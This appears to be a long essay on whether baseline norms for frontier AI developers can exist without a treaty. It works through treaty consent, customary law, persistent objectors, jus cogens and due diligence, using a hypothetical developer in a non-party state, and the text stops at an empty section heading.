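# Universal baseline norms for AI developers and treaty-based governance of frontier AI

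## Who an international norm binds, and whose consent it needs

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Governments and researchers usually identify them by the computation used to train them, by what they can do, or by both. Many people want international rules because a badly made system can cause harm outside the country where its developer works. Some proposals would set a baseline norm, a minimum rule for every developer (the company or other body that trains a frontier system), whether or not the developer or its home state has accepted it. Others would have states negotiate a treaty, a written agreement that binds only the states that accept it. Whether a baseline norm can exist without a treaty depends first on old and fairly settled law about who can impose obligations on whom.

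In a hypothetical case, a company called Brask trains a frontier model at a data centre in Ruvia, a state with no AI legislation. The model is very good at breaking into the software that runs power grids. Brask did not test for this and has done little to protect the model against theft. Forty other states have a treaty that requires safety testing before any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. Ruvia took part in the negotiations but disliked the result and never joined. Brask has not signed anything either. Which rules bind Brask?

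### Two kinds of consent

Brask's refusal has no legal weight. If Ruvia's parliament passed a testing law, Brask would have to obey it, as it already obeys Ruvia's tax code. Ruvia's refusal does have legal weight, because no state can legislate for another. *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman, 2021), a paper on AI and international law, describes domestic law as a vertical order, with a sovereign above its subjects, and international law as a horizontal one among notionally equal states. International law therefore generally prohibits a state's conduct only if that state has consented to the prohibition, through a treaty or custom.

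Debates about AI often confuse a state's consent to a treaty with a developer's consent to the rules that follow from it. A state can bind developers without their consent, just as it binds builders through building regulations. If Ruvia had joined the treaty and Brask objected, Ruvia's regulators and courts would handle the dispute. If Brask had promised to test its models while Ruvia stayed out, no law would back the promise. The hard case is a developer whose home state has refused to join.

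It is hard partly because international duties fall mainly on states. Chesterman explains that a state is responsible for people and bodies that exercise governmental authority, but not directly for a private company's acts. The state may, however, be responsible for failing to guard against harm abroad. There are exceptions. International criminal law puts some duties directly on individuals, and the UN Security Council can take enforcement action inside a state, without that state's agreement, against a threat to the peace. But the Council's power still comes from a treaty, the UN Charter, which Ruvia accepted if it is a UN member.

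### How a treaty reaches a company

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the basic rules. Governments first agree on a text. Each state then consents to be bound, often by ratification, a formal act addressed to the other states. Under Article 26, a treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. Article 27 bars a party from citing its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty. A treaty covers each party's entire territory unless it indicates otherwise.

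To impose a treaty's requirements on companies, a state normally has to pass a statute, give a regulator the power to inspect and punish, and fund that regulator. *International law and advanced AI* (Baker, 2024), a survey of possible binding controls, describes this as one of two ways for an AI treaty to get private laboratories to comply. The other is for the treaty to place obligations on corporations directly, which Baker calls less common. Even then, he expects states would have to do most of the enforcing.

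A state can join a treaty without passing the law needed to carry it out. The Genocide Convention of 1948 obliges its parties to enact legislation that gives effect to it. On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that hears disputes between states, held Myanmar responsible for genocide against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. It also found that Myanmar had never passed the necessary legislation and ordered it to do so, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026). Something similar, on a far smaller moral scale, could happen with AI. A state that joined the testing treaty but passed no law would be in breach towards the other parties, while its developers might be breaking no rule that its own courts could apply.

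Ruvia has not even reached that stage. It is a non-party, and under Article 34 of the United Nations convention a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for such a state without its consent. An obligation arises only if the parties intend to create it and the outside state expressly accepts it in writing. For a right, the convention presumes assent unless there is some sign to the contrary. The forty states could therefore offer Ruvia a right to their safety research and treat its silence as assent, but they would need its express written acceptance to oblige it to test. If they procured Ruvia's agreement to the treaty by a threat or use of force that violates the UN Charter, the treaty would be void.

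Unless the treaty provides otherwise, an amendment also binds only the parties that accept it. This matters for any rule with a number in it, such as a compute threshold. If thirty of the forty states agree to lower the threshold and the other ten refuse, those ten keep the old one. Negotiators can avoid this by writing a different amendment procedure into the treaty at the start, but the parties have to accept that procedure too.

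Under Article 38, a treaty rule may still bind a state that refused to join the treaty if the rule becomes customary law, though that change is neither automatic nor easy to prove.

### Custom, and the state that objects

Customary international law is unwritten law that grows out of what states do. The UN General Assembly resolution *Identification of customary international law* (2018) contains the accepted test, in an annex of sixteen conclusions by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. States must have a general practice, meaning conduct that is widespread, representative and consistent. They must also follow it out of a sense of legal right or obligation, which lawyers call *opinio juris*. The practice does not need to have lasted for any minimum period.

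The two elements of customary international law, state practice and the belief that the law requires it, each need their own evidence. The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) cites the ICJ's remark that states observe many points of ceremony and protocol almost without exception, out of courtesy or tradition. Such practice does not create law, and neither does a conviction that something ought to be the law if no practice supports it. Many of the rules proposed for frontier AI are prohibitions, which are hard to establish as custom because a state complies by doing nothing, and someone then has to show that it held back because it thought the law required it.

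The exclusive economic zone, the belt of sea in which a coastal state controls fishing and other resources, is a familiar example of customary law. The ICJ found it incontestable that state practice had made the zone part of customary law. At the time, the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which contains detailed rules for the zone, was not yet in force. A state could therefore have the right to a zone, and the duty to respect other states' zones, without being a party to the convention.

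Under the UN General Assembly text, the practice that counts towards customary international law is mainly that of states and, in certain cases, that of international organisations. The conduct of anyone else, including AI developers, may help in assessing what states do, but it does not itself create custom. If every developer in the world ran the same safety tests for ten years, that alone would not create a customary rule. Statutes requiring the tests would count as practice, as would court decisions and official acts, but a lawyer would still have to ask whether the governments concerned thought international law required the tests.

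Unlike a treaty, customary international law can bind a state that never expressly agreed to it. A state's silence may count as acceptance if it was able to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. To stay outside an emerging rule, a state must be a persistent objector, which means it must object clearly while the rule is still forming, make the objection known to other states, and maintain it afterwards. The objector must prove that it did all this. The International Law Commission says there is no "subsequent objector", so a state that first objects once the rule exists is too late to be exempt.

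Norway is the textbook example. In the International Court of Justice's *Fisheries Case* (1951), Britain challenged the lines from which Norway measured its coastal waters, partly by invoking a ten-mile limit on lines across the mouths of bays. The court replied that states had adopted different lengths, so no general ten-mile rule existed. It added that the limit could not bind Norway anyway, because Norway had always opposed applying it to the Norwegian coast. Norway's objection was thus a second ground for a result the court had already reached, which makes the case slightly weaker authority than its fame suggests. The first ground matters as much for AI, because a general rule does not form for any state when enough states follow different practices.

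Ruvia can exempt itself from a new customary rule on AI testing, but only by objecting early and in public. It cannot exempt itself from long-established rules to which it never objected. The one lawyers most often apply to AI is due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable measures to stop activities under its control from causing serious harm abroad. That duty would bind Ruvia, and would affect Brask only through what Ruvia did in response.

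Custom can also form within a limited group of states, usually in one region but possibly linked by a shared interest or activity. The forty treaty parties might develop such a custom among themselves, but it would not bind Ruvia.

### Norms that override a state's refusal

A few norms bind a state even if it objects to them. Article 53 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a peremptory norm, or *jus cogens*, as one that the international community of states as a whole accepts as allowing no derogation. A treaty is void if it conflicts with such a norm when states conclude it. The ban on slavery is a clear example, so two states cannot make a valid treaty to trade in slaves. A state that had opposed the ban from the beginning would still have to respect it, because the persistent objector rule does not apply to peremptory norms.

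Peremptory norms are the nearest thing in existing law to a baseline for everyone. The International Law Commission's *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2022) sets two requirements for them. The norm must already belong to general international law, most commonly as custom, and "a very large and representative majority of States" must accept that nobody may depart from it. The views of companies, scientists or campaigners may supply context but do not count towards that majority. A peremptory norm therefore still needs the collective consent of nearly all states, but a lone hold-out cannot block it.

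The Commission attached a list of eight such norms, which it describes as non-exhaustive:

- the prohibitions of aggression, genocide and crimes against humanity;
- the basic rules of international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict);
- the prohibitions of racial discrimination and apartheid, of slavery and of torture;
- the right of self-determination.

None of the eight mentions a technology. A government that committed genocide would break the second prohibition on the list whether or not it used an AI system. None of the eight covers Brask's untested model on a server in Ruvia. A rule about training or testing such models would need both findings made anew to become peremptory.

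Peremptory norms also give rise to obligations *erga omnes*, duties that a state owes to all other states together. The ICJ introduced the idea in its Barcelona Traction judgment, where, as Memeti recounts, it gave four examples: the outlawing of aggression and genocide, and protection from slavery and racial discrimination. Any state may object to the breach of such a duty, even though a state can usually invoke only wrongs done to itself.

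The Myanmar case is a recent use of a closely related idea. The Gambia brought the case although it had suffered no injury. It relied on the common interest of all parties to the Genocide Convention in seeing the convention kept, according to the law firm Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026). Lawyers call this narrower kind of duty *erga omnes partes*, because a state owes it only to the treaty's other parties. The court upheld the claim of genocide by nine votes to six and allowed The Gambia to seek reparation on behalf of the victims.

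A state with the right to complain about a breach still needs a court with jurisdiction to hear the complaint. The Gambia could sue Myanmar because Article IX of the Genocide Convention lets a party take disputes under the convention to the ICJ, according to Outlook India's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Committed Genocide Against Rohingya, Cites 10,000 Deaths*. The court's jurisdiction therefore depended on a treaty Myanmar had accepted, even though the ban on genocide does not depend on one. The ICJ's rulings are binding, but Regan points out in *UN top court finds Myanmar guilty of committing genocide against Rohingya minority* that the court has no power to enforce them. Enforcement is left to the Security Council, if it chooses to act.

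### Declarations and promises

Many of the norms that governments and companies refer to have no binding force. Declarations, codes and guidelines that states or international bodies adopt without making them legally binding are usually called soft law. One example is the UN General Assembly's 1975 Declaration on Torture, which is not law even though the prohibition of torture is peremptory. In 2012 the appeal judges at Cambodia's special tribunal for Khmer Rouge crimes held that, because the declaration was non-binding, they needed further evidence before they could treat its definition of torture as customary international law. The International Law Commission cites this ruling with other cases on the weight of resolutions.

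Such texts can still help a rule develop, either by giving states wording to copy into their own laws or by showing what governments believe the law to be. Their value as evidence of that belief depends partly on how states voted. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ considered a series of General Assembly resolutions on the illegality of their use. Several had drawn substantial numbers of negative votes and abstentions, and the court concluded that the resolutions fell short of establishing *opinio juris*.

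A developer makes a voluntary commitment without any law compelling it. The best-known precedent in science is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where more than a hundred biologists agreed on guidelines for splicing genes. The guidelines matched containment to an experiment's estimated risk and deferred the most dangerous kinds of experiment. Chesterman doubts that AI researchers could repeat this, because almost all the biologists worked at public institutions and most of the field's leading figures could fit in one meeting. Many countries soon turned the guidelines into laws or conditions of funding, which also applied to researchers who hadn't agreed to them.

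### The sources of rules compared

The term "obligations *erga omnes*" describes some duties that arise from custom or peremptory norms. More states may object to a breach of these duties than to a breach of ordinary ones. The table has no row for them because they are not a separate source.

| Source of the rule | Whom it binds | Whose consent it needs | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National law | People and companies within the state's jurisdiction | The state's lawmakers; never the company | The state's regulators, police and courts |
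| Treaty | The states that are parties; companies usually only through national law | Each state, separately | The other parties, and an international court if the state has accepted its jurisdiction; against companies, the home state |
| Customary international law | All states except persistent objectors | General acceptance among states; silence may count as acceptance | Other states, and an international court with jurisdiction |
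| Peremptory norm | All states, including those that objected | A very large and representative majority of states | Any state may invoke a breach, and all must cooperate by lawful means to end a serious one |
| Soft law | Nobody, as a matter of law | The states or bodies that adopt it | Nobody; political pressure only |
| Voluntary commitment | No legal duty; the developer has only given its word | The developer | The developer itself, with pressure from customers, staff and the public |

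## The view that customary law already sets a baseline

Ruvia never joined the testing treaty, but it never objected to the older customary duty of due diligence. Some lawyers believe that existing law requires a state like Ruvia to regulate a company like Brask. If they are right, a baseline already exists without a new treaty, although it binds governments directly and developers only through them.

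Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in detail in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that every state has a legal obligation to act against the possibility that AI will cause human extinction. They treat the size of the risk as unknown and rely on the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not excuse delay, and on the right to life, which obliges states to protect people as well as not to kill them. They conclude that governments must regulate whoever builds the technology, including private companies.

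### The argument from precaution

Druzin and colleagues claim only that the risk of extinction is above zero and that nobody can say by how much. They cite a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, over a third of whom believed that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They warn that people might lose control of a system more intelligent than they are, or that the system might pursue a goal in a way its makers never intended. They say that, unlike with climate change, there may be only one chance to get it right. A survey of opinion is thin evidence that a danger exists, but they need to show only that the danger is plausible, and the rest of their argument is about law.

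The best-known wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development. Under it, states facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Vanuatu's ambassador to the UN had argued for precaution more bluntly, saying "The proof, we fear, will kill us" during the 1991 climate negotiations, when scientists were less sure that people were warming the planet.

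All of this concerns the environment, so to apply the principle to AI, Druzin and colleagues have to show that it extends further. They point to treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, and to a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on food safety and animal and plant health that lets members adopt provisional measures when the evidence is insufficient. They also note that the Rio Declaration makes human beings its central concern. From this they infer that precaution has become a general principle of international law, a source that courts use alongside treaties and custom, and that it covers any threat to humanity's existence.

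That inference is open to dispute, and Druzin and colleagues cite much of the contrary authority themselves. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body observed that the precautionary principle still awaited an authoritative formulation, at least outside environmental law. A WTO panel added in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a principle of general or customary international law. The seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea went further in 2011, but saw only "a trend towards" customary status. Since those rulings the law has mostly become more favourable to precaution, but the changes concern pollution and climate. The argument about AI depends on the principle applying outside environmental law, where support for it is weakest.

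Lawyers also disagree about whether the principle obliges a state to act or only gives it a defence if it chooses to act. Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade, a judge of the ICJ, thought it could amount to an obligation. James Crawford's standard textbook offers a weaker reading, in which it justifies regulation when the evidence is unclear. That reading has some practical value. In a dispute over asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that a government setting health policy may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. The forty treaty states might use that reasoning to defend a ban on Brask's products, but under the weaker reading Ruvia would have no duty to act.

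A version more demanding than either requires the developer to prove its product safe before a state lets it onto the market. Druzin and colleagues find this logical for AI because the developer holds most of the relevant information, but they concede that it lacks sufficient international support. The ICJ declined to reverse the burden of proof in this way in its 2010 Pulp Mills judgment.

The law professor John McGinnis, a critic of AI regulation, objects to precaution on other grounds. He argues that the benefits of AI are certain and the existential risks speculative, so regulation of those risks should wait until officials know more. Druzin and colleagues reply that the Rio wording calls for cost-effective measures, meaning the cheapest way to reach a given level of safety, and does not require states to weigh safety against economic gain. They add that Cass Sunstein, whose book *Laws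 of Fear* supplies much of the case against precaution, makes an exception for potential catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. These are good answers to the charge that precaution is irrational, but they do not help show that it is law.

### The right to life

The right to life is a stronger basis, because nearly everyone accepts that it is binding. It appears in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and in the main regional human rights treaties. Druzin and colleagues also treat it as customary law, which would bind Ruvia even if it had joined none of these treaties.

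The right to life prohibits a state's own agents from taking life arbitrarily, which covers a government laboratory but not Brask. It also places a positive obligation on states to protect people from threats that others create. The European Court of Human Rights has applied this obligation to natural disasters as well as to human conduct, so an AI system that nobody controlled could also trigger it.

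Uncertainty is the greater difficulty. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a case about police protection, the European Court asked whether the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to the life of particular people. A claim about extinction would probably fail that test, since nobody can show that the risk is immediate. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, has since taken a broader approach. Its General Comment No. 36 requires states to respond to reasonably foreseeable threats to life, and a state can be in breach even if nobody dies. In a complaint against Australia, the committee considered danger from sea-level rise ten to fifteen years ahead. The European Court has also found that states have a duty to regulate dangerous activities, such as a waste site or a reservoir near people's homes, before any particular threat has materialised.

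Druzin and colleagues read these developments together as making precaution part of the right to life. That reading is reasonable, but it requires a larger inference than it seems to. The general comment expressly endorses precaution for environmental degradation, climate change and unsustainable development, but contains nothing comparable about technology. Engineers know how a reservoir fails and what the water does afterwards, whereas experts disagree about whether the events that would make AI deadly can happen at all. A government could therefore argue in good faith that such a threat is not yet "reasonably foreseeable".

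It could not say so as easily about Brask. A model that can break into power grid software threatens hospitals and water supplies, and a competent tester could find out in advance what it can do. The argument from the right to life is stronger for this smaller danger than for extinction, which Druzin and colleagues write about.

In a 2017 advisory opinion, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights said that a state can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad if the activity that caused it originated in the state's territory or under its effective control. The Human Rights Committee takes a similar view, which the United States has disputed.

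Human rights law does have a practical advantage, because several human rights bodies already hear complaints, whereas a claimant who relies on precaution alone may find no tribunal with jurisdiction. Climate campaigners have used human rights bodies for this reason, and Druzin and colleagues expect that litigants could do the same with AI.

### Three cases on harm across borders

An older line of authority depends on neither precaution nor human rights. The ICJ traced it back to the Trail Smelter arbitration in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), which concerns climate change. Fumes from a privately owned smelter in Canada had damaged land in the United States, and the tribunal held Canada responsible. It ruled in 1941 that no state has the right to permit such a use of its territory if the consequences are serious and "clear and convincing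 evidence" establishes the injury.

The Corfu Channel case arose after mines in Albanian waters damaged British warships. The ICJ held in 1949 that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. The court did not limit this duty to pollution or any other kind of harm, so the case is the most useful of the three precedents for AI. But the word "knowingly" gives Ruvia a defence, because Brask never tested its model and Ruvia's officials may not know what it can do.

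In the Pulp Mills case, Argentina complained about mills that Uruguay had authorised on the river between them. The court said in its 2010 judgment that a state must use all the means at its disposal to avoid activities on its territory that cause significant damage to another state's environment. It added that the state must pass suitable rules, enforce them vigilantly and exercise administrative control. That weakens a plea of ignorance, because a government that makes no effort to find out what its industries are doing is hardly vigilant. However, the judgment concerns environmental damage, and a blackout caused by a cyberattack is a different kind of harm.

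A lawyer who wanted to hold Ruvia to a duty over Brask would therefore have to combine the breadth of the duty in Corfu Channel with the active supervision required in Pulp Mills. Logic doesn't rule this out, and the ICJ itself derived the environmental duty in Pulp Mills from the more general one in Corfu Channel. But the combination would be new, and a court would have to be willing to accept it.

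### What a host state would have to do

Due diligence is a standard of conduct that requires a state to make a proper effort. A state that does so is not in breach merely because harm occurs. If Ruvia had supervised Brask carefully and thieves had still stolen the model, Ruvia would have met its duty.

The middle column of this table shows what courts have said a proper effort involves. Their rulings, as reported by the United Nations and Druzin and colleagues, concern other subjects, so the right-hand column applies them to Ruvia by analogy.

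| Element | Where it comes from | What it could mean for Ruvia |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The ICJ's climate opinion: states must actively seek the science they need to judge a risk | Ask Brask what its model can do, and employ people able to check the answer |
| Assessment | The same opinion: states should assess risks, including cumulative ones | Require tests for dangerous capabilities before training or release |
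| Licensing and security | The European Court of Human Rights, on dangerous activities | License large training runs and set rules against theft of the model |
| Monitoring and enforcement | Pulp Mills, and a 2024 opinion of the law of the sea tribunal | Fund a regulator that can inspect a data centre and stop a training run |
| Notification | The climate opinion, and a 2001 order of the law of the sea tribunal on a British nuclear plant | Warn states whose power grids the model could attack, and consult them |
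| Redress | The European Court of Human Rights, on the right to life | Investigate after a disaster, hold those at fault to account and compensate victims |

The seabed chamber's 2011 opinion is perhaps the closest parallel to AI in this body of law. It concerned private contractors who explore the deep ocean floor under a state's sponsorship, in conditions that scientists understand poorly. The chamber said that the sponsoring state must take all appropriate measures to prevent damage, even when the evidence is insufficient, provided there are "plausible indications of potential risks". A frontier developer is also a private operator doing work that no one fully understands. The parallel is weaker in that the sponsoring states had accepted the Law of the Sea Convention and chosen to sponsor the contractors, whereas Ruvia has only let Brask build a data centre.

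None of the elements in the table sets a number. A lawyer could argue that Ruvia ought to require some testing, but not that it must require a particular test or adopt a particular compute threshold. The standard also varies with a state's means. The ICJ accepted that a state without the capacity to obtain scientific information, or to act on it, may still meet the standard if it fails to take preventive measures. This is fair to poor countries, but it would also give a careless developer a reason to look for a host state with very few experts. However, a state able to accommodate a large data centre might struggle to argue that it could not afford inspectors.

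### The climate opinion of July 2025

In March 2023, at Vanuatu's initiative, the UN General Assembly asked the ICJ what international law requires of states on climate change and what follows if they fail (law firm Withers, *ICJ Issues Landmark Opinion On Climate Change*, 2025). The court answered unanimously on 23 July 2025. An advisory opinion does not bind states as a judgment binds the parties to a case, but lawyers treat it as strong evidence of what the law is.

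The court rejected several participants' argument that the climate treaties are a specialised body of law that displaces the general rules. Under that argument, a state that kept to the Paris Agreement would owe nothing more, and a state outside it would presumably owe very little. The court found no inconsistency between the treaties and the general rules, and no sign that the parties had intended the treaties to displace those rules. Mayer (2026), in *The ICJ’s application of customary international law to climate change mitigation*, reports the court's conclusion that treaty and customary obligations "retain a separate existence" and that lawyers should interpret them consistently.

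The court named two customary duties: to prevent significant harm to the environment, and to cooperate in protecting it. It also rejected some states' argument that the duty of prevention covers only direct harm from one country to another, like the fumes from Trail, and not a global process to which everyone contributes. The court had already extended the duty to areas beyond any state's control in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, and now applied it to the climate system. It added that a risk may count as significant even if it results from the combined acts of many states and companies and nobody can work out each one's share.

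Under the opinion, a state's rules must cover private as well as public operators within its jurisdiction or control, and the state must monitor and enforce those rules effectively.

The customary duties apply to all states, whether or not they have joined the climate treaties. *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025), from the sustainable development think tank IISD, explains why this matters for states that withdraw, and Mayer connects it with the United States' decision to leave the Paris Agreement a second time. Membership still makes a practical difference, because full, good-faith compliance with the treaties suggests that a state is substantially meeting its customary duties, though it does not settle the question. Cooperating with the treaties' members in an equivalent way can count similarly in a non-party's favor. A non-party that does not do so carries "the full burden of demonstrating"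 that its policies satisfy customary law.

If a court applied the same approach to the forty-state testing treaty, Ruvia could still stay out and would owe nothing under the treaty itself. But it would have to explain what it was doing about Brask instead, which would be a real burden for a government with no AI legislation. The treaty would have helped create that burden even though Ruvia had refused to join.

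The court also held that states owe these climate obligations *erga omnes*, according to *A landmark climate verdict* by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Withers explains that an uninjured state may therefore demand that a breach stop but may not claim reparation for itself.

The opinion gives less guidance on how to tell whether a state has complied. The court called the required standard "stringent" and said that its content must be objective, but also that it depends on what is reasonable in each state's circumstances. Mayer finds little clarity in this. He infers from the opinion, which does not say so directly, that judges could look for signs of diligence such as long-term plans, targets, policies consistent with the targets and a requirement to assess major projects. A state that repeatedly failed to take such steps would be presumed in breach unless it could show otherwise. The European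 Court of Human Rights reasoned similarly when it found critical gaps in Switzerland's climate policy.

A judge could apply this method to AI without much difficulty. A country with several frontier developers but no testing rule, regulator, security requirements or channel for warning its neighbours would look negligent on any view. But a judge could not use the method to choose between two governments that have all of these measures and differ only in how strict they are. In the climate case, Judge Nolte rejected the idea that a court could derive fixed quantitative obligations from the general duty alone, because judges would then be making climate policy. A court asked to set a compute threshold would face the same objection.

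### From emissions to AI models

The climate opinion supports several parts of the argument about AI by confirming that customary duties continue to apply alongside treaties, bind states that have not joined those treaties, and require states to regulate private business. But its reasoning relies on facts about the climate that so far have no equivalent in AI.

The most important of these is the state of the evidence. The court set a stringent standard because the risk to the climate is "indisputably established". It accepted the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as the best available science. It added that the standard becomes more demanding when generally recognised evidence shows that significant harm is highly probable. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that there is no scientific consensus on whether AI threatens humanity's existence.

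Their argument still has some force. The court also said that risk depends on both probability and severity, and that a state must do more when the possible harm is more serious. Extinction is as serious as a harm can be, so even a small probability of it might trigger some duty. The seabed chamber's reference to plausible indications supports this reading. But the method requires at least a rough idea of the probability. If the mere possibility of extinction were enough, almost any estimate above zero would justify almost any measure, and states would have good reason to refuse a rule with no clear limit. The evidence is much stronger for a duty to investigate the risk than for a duty to halt development.

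The court's opinion also gives precaution a smaller role than Druzin and colleagues do. The court listed it among the principles that guide states and judges in interpreting the rules, separately from the two customary duties. In that role, precaution helps determine how much care a state must take once a duty applies, whereas Druzin and colleagues use it to establish that states have a duty over AI at all.

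State practice is another difficulty for this view. Druzin and colleagues surveyed existing regulation and found almost nothing aimed at preventing extinction. They noted that President Trump had revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, that California's governor had vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk, and that the European Union's AI Act did not directly confront the danger. They present this as the gap that international law must fill, but an opponent could use the same survey to show that states do not believe the law already obliges them to address the danger. Ministers and the UN Secretary-General have expressed worry about existential danger in speeches, but this is not evidence of *opinio juris*.

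A reasonable reply is that a new technology does not need its own custom if an existing duty is general enough to cover it. Mayer describes the ICJ's reasoning on climate change as a deduction from broader obligations found in earlier cases, and the court did not ask whether states had a distinct practice of preventing harm to the climate system. But the climate system is part of the environment, so the court only had to apply an environmental duty to it. The court could also draw on a dense network of climate treaties, which in Judge Nolte's view give substance to the general duties. The same deduction for AI would have to extend a duty about environmental harm to other kinds of harm, with far less treaty law to define reasonable care.

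AI is an easier case than climate change in one respect, because only a few companies train frontier models, in known places, whereas almost every human activity adds to climate change. If Brask's model damaged a foreign power grid, investigators might trace it to a single developer and a single host state, much as the Trail tribunal could trace the fumes to one smelter. But a criminal group might also steal the model, run it in a third country and attack a fourth. The only conduct in Ruvia would then be careless training and weak security. The three classic cases do not settle whether Ruvia would be responsible for the attack.

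Even if customary law already set a baseline, compensation would be uncertain. Tran (2026) finds in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that research on responsible AI has concentrated on preventing harm and neglected what happens afterwards. She argues that attribution, liability and compensation remain poorly developed, especially for harm that crosses borders.

Brask itself would not have broken international law. Druzin and colleagues accept that human rights law places no direct legal obligation on private companies. The UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights ask companies to respect those rights but are not legally binding. If Ruvia neglected its duty, other states could complain to Ruvia, but Brask could continue training until Ruvia's government told it to stop.

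## Proposals to bind developers directly

Proposals to reach developers like Brask without waiting for their home states to agree rely on peremptory norms (which no state may depart from, even by treaty), criminal trials of individuals, or the UN Security Council's power to give orders to every UN member. The UN Human Rights Council has also endorsed principles that apply to companies whatever their home states do, but these are not law.

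### A peremptory ban on uncontrollable AI

A peremptory ban on building AI that nobody can control would bind Ruvia despite its objections. States can sometimes justify breaking an ordinary rule by pleading necessity or by showing that they were responding to another state's breach, but under the International Law Commission's 2022 conclusions, nothing excuses the breach of a peremptory norm. A government that built an uncontrollable system because it feared that a rival was about to build one could therefore use neither justification.

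The purpose of peremptory norms also seems to favour a ban. The International Law Commission describes them as protecting the fundamental values of the international community. It quotes the ICJ's 1951 description of genocide as denying entire human groups the right to exist. It also cites Italy's view that peremptory law exists to forbid acts that endanger whole states and peoples. If an AI system could kill everyone, building it would surely be such an act.

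Even an important norm is peremptory only if it meets two criteria. Anyone who claims this status for a norm must produce evidence that it meets both, and a ban on uncontrollable AI currently meets neither.

The first requirement for a peremptory norm is that it already belongs to general international law, usually as custom. In *Buell v. Mitchell* (2001), an American appeals court held that abolition of the death penalty could not be a peremptory norm because it was not even customary. Only 61 countries, about 32 percent, had completely abolished the penalty. A ban on uncontrollable AI has even less state practice behind it, since Druzin and colleagues found almost no regulation aimed at preventing extinction.

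The International Law Commission leaves open two other starting points, treaty provisions and general principles of law, but acknowledges that little practice supports either. Druzin and colleagues believe that precaution is one such general principle. Even if they are right, precaution requires a state to take care under uncertainty, and a lawyer would still have to explain how that duty became an absolute ban. A treaty looks more promising because its rules can help form a customary rule that may later become peremptory, but states would have to negotiate the treaty first.

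The second criterion is that a very large and representative majority of states accepts that nobody may depart from the norm. The International Law Commission explains that a simple majority is too small and that the acceptance must also extend across regions, legal systems and cultures. This acceptance is separate from *opinio juris*, because a government may believe that the law forbids something and still think that two states could agree to make an exception.

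Recent diplomacy suggests that such a majority is a long way off. In November 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). A Russian report, CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), puts the abstentions at 42. The draft dealt with civilian AI and included language against a few companies and states monopolising the technology. Fewer than half of the UN's 193 members voted for it, even though such resolutions are not binding. CNews reports that Western governments objected mainly to its provisions on sharing technology, so the vote shows that states are divided even over general principles, but it does not measure support for a ban on dangerous AI.

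The talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets with little or no human intervention, are a closer comparison because they concern prohibitions. About 100 countries favoured binding rules when a round of negotiations ended in Geneva in November 2026, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the meeting agreed only to continue work on possible rules until 2028. About 100 states are a majority, but not a very large one. They were also asking for a new rule, whereas a peremptory norm requires states to accept that an overriding rule already exists.

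Supporters of a ban could reasonably object that the existing norms did not have to pass tests this strict. The International Law Commission admits that it did not apply its own criteria when it drew up its list of eight. It collected norms it had called peremptory in earlier work and left out others it had mentioned, such as the prohibition of piracy. The absence of AI from the list therefore proves very little. But the eight are supported by long records of treaties and judgments. A new AI norm has no such record, so it would have to rely on the criteria.

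Even a successful ban would be hard to maintain, because only a later norm of the same rank can modify a peremptory norm. That suits a ban on slavery, whose meaning does not depend on technology. A ban on "uncontrollable" AI would need a test of what counts as control, and researchers would want to revise the test as they learned more. If states put a compute threshold in the norm, they would need another very large majority to change the number. Negotiators could keep the norm general and put the tests in a separate instrument, but states would have to agree on that too.

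A peremptory ban would not bind Brask directly either, because the International Law Commission's conclusions generally apply to states. Ruvia would have to stop Brask, and every other state could demand that Ruvia do so.

### Uses of AI that existing norms already prohibit

The eight existing norms already apply to AI without amendment. If Ruvia's government used Brask's model to list members of an ethnic minority so that soldiers could kill them, it would commit genocide, just as it would if clerks had compiled the list by hand. If its army deployed a weapon that could not distinguish civilians from soldiers, it would violate the basic rules of international humanitarian law.

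López Rivera, in an article on AI and peremptory norms, proposes a UN AI Oversight Council and a new category of norms called "Digital Jus Cogens" that would explicitly prohibit certain uses of AI. López Rivera identifies three high-risk areas: autonomous weapons, mass surveillance by states, and the extraction of developing countries' data without fair safeguards. Existing norms already cover the worst conduct in the first two. For example, a state that used face recognition to enforce racial segregation would be practising apartheid. A separate digital category might make this clearer to officials and engineers, but it would not add to the prohibition. Unfair extraction of data does not obviously fall under any of the eight existing norms, so a ban on it would have to meet the same two criteria as a ban on uncontrollable AI.

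The existing norms are much less useful against accidents. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, so a developer that lost control of a model would not commit genocide even if many people died. The eight norms are strong rules against governments that use AI to commit atrocities, but Brask's offence, if any, is carelessness.

### International crimes

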